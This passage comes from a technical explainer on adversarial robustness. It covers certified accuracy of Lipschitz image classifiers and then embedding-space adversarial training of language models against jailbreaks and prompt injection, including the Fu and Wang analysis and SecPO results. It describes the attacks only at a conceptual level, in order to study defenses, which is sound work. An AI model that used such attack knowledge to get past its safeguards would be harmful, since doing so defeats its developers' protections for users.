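can then change the predicted class. A perturbation of size $r$ moves the vector of scores by at most $Lr$. The lead of one score over another shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, and in that case it shrinks by $\sqrt2\,Lr$. If $L=1$ and the two highest scores are 1.5 and 0.8, the prediction is safe up to a distance of $0.7/\sqrt2\approx0.49$.

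The guarantee is that the prediction stays the same throughout the certified region, but that prediction can be wrong. Certified accuracy at a given radius therefore counts only test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the formula gives at least that radius. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound.

This formula is almost useless for an ordinary network, because the product of its layers' spectral norms is usually a very loose bound. Lipschitz networks avoid this looseness by using layers that don't stretch their inputs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a recent example, combines orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, with operations that shift part of the signal to neighbouring positions in the image. Its nonlinear units take absolute values directly, without the two-layer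 ReLU construction that doubles the bound. Training then favours large differences between the top score and the others.

The table gives the certified accuracy of their networks at three ℓ2 radii. The "extra data" are synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 million parameters | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
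| CIFAR-10, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 512 million, extra data | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

Without extra data, the larger CIFAR-10 network had better clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust overfitting and found that synthetic images countered it. So the need for data remains even under a strict limit on the Lipschitz constant, which restricts capacity more directly than adversarial training does.

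On ImageNet, a two-billion-parameter version had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, had 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy.

Adversarially trained networks score much higher, even against much larger perturbations, but without a guarantee. The CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.6% accuracy at 4/255 for a large Swin transformer with 78.5% clean accuracy. The model came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models.

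Robustness results can be compared directly only when they use the same norm. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 on a CIFAR-10 image covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to about 2/255, because $108/\sqrt{3072}\approx1.95$. An ℓ2 certificate of 1 on a standard ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.66/255. These ℓ∞ radii are several times smaller than the budgets in the AutoAttack tests. Lipschitz networks are the better choice when a guarantee within a small radius matters more than high accuracy against known attacks.

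Other methods give guarantees but require more computation. A formal verifier tries to prove that a network is stable around a given input. For ReLU networks, this problem is NP-complete if the verifier must always reach an answer. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and raising that probability takes more copies.

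### Perturbing the embeddings of a language model

For images, the attacker and the trainer can use the same set of perturbations. This is harder for language models because an attacker changes words, and searching for the worst wording means trying discrete substitutions. But a language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector called an embedding, and PGD can search quickly for the worst small change to these embeddings.

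*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), by Xhonneux and colleagues, uses this shortcut to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful prompt $x$, let $y$ be a harmful answer, and let $\tilde y$ be a safe one. In the form given by Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, the method minimizes

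$$-\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\;-\;\mathbb E\,\log p_\theta(y'\mid x').$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely while moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The second term trains the model on ordinary instructions $x'$ with good answers $y'$ so that it stays useful.

Penalty arguments apply to this attack much as they do to attacks on images. To first order, the attacker can raise the log-probability of the harmful answer by ε times the sum of the ℓ2 norms of its gradients with respect to each token's embedding. In ordinary adversarial training, the extra loss under attack is always positive, but here it need not be, because the attacker maximizes the probability of the harmful answer while the trainer's loss also depends on the safe one. The perturbation could make both answers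 more likely and even lower the trainer's loss.

This analysis of small perturbations doesn't cover changes of wording. If the nearest other token's embedding is at a distance of 1 and ε is 0.1, every token substitution falls outside the allowed region. A jailbreak may also add a long suffix, which changes the number of embeddings. A small gradient at the original prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond to a rewritten one.

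Fu and Wang try to explain why training on embeddings helps against real jailbreaks. They study a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and prove an upper bound on its error under attack. The bound falls as the embedding budget used in training grows, and it also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix. If these are 4 and 0.5, an embedding budget of 1 covers input changes of up to 0.25 in one direction and 2 in another, so protection is uneven. But the attacker in this model shifts continuous input vectors, so the theorem doesn't cover token substitutions. The result makes the method's success on text more plausible but doesn't explain it.

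The theory led Fu and Wang to add the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values to the training objective, as a penalty that depends only on the weights. Here, too, the penalty complemented adversarial training. In tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks, combining the two balanced robustness and usefulness better than training with embedding attacks alone.

*MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with some discrete attacks, which use real text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), this combination improves on embedding attacks alone and takes about as long to run. The same paper describes a 2025 finding that training on adversarial suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. If so, developers who train on text attacks may be able to keep them short.

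Training against embedding attacks doesn't always help. *SecPO* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which text from an outside source, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model should ignore. Attackers in this setting can supply only text. The baseline trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer good responses to bad ones on a fixed set of injected texts. The researchers then added embedding perturbations in six configurations that varied in position and search effort. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 1.8% for the fixed texts alone. The researchers switched to searching for new injected texts during training, and after about 30 training steps that search rarely found an injection that worked. The comparison covers one model and a baseline that already blocked nearly all attacks, so it doesn't rule out embedding methods for other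 uses.
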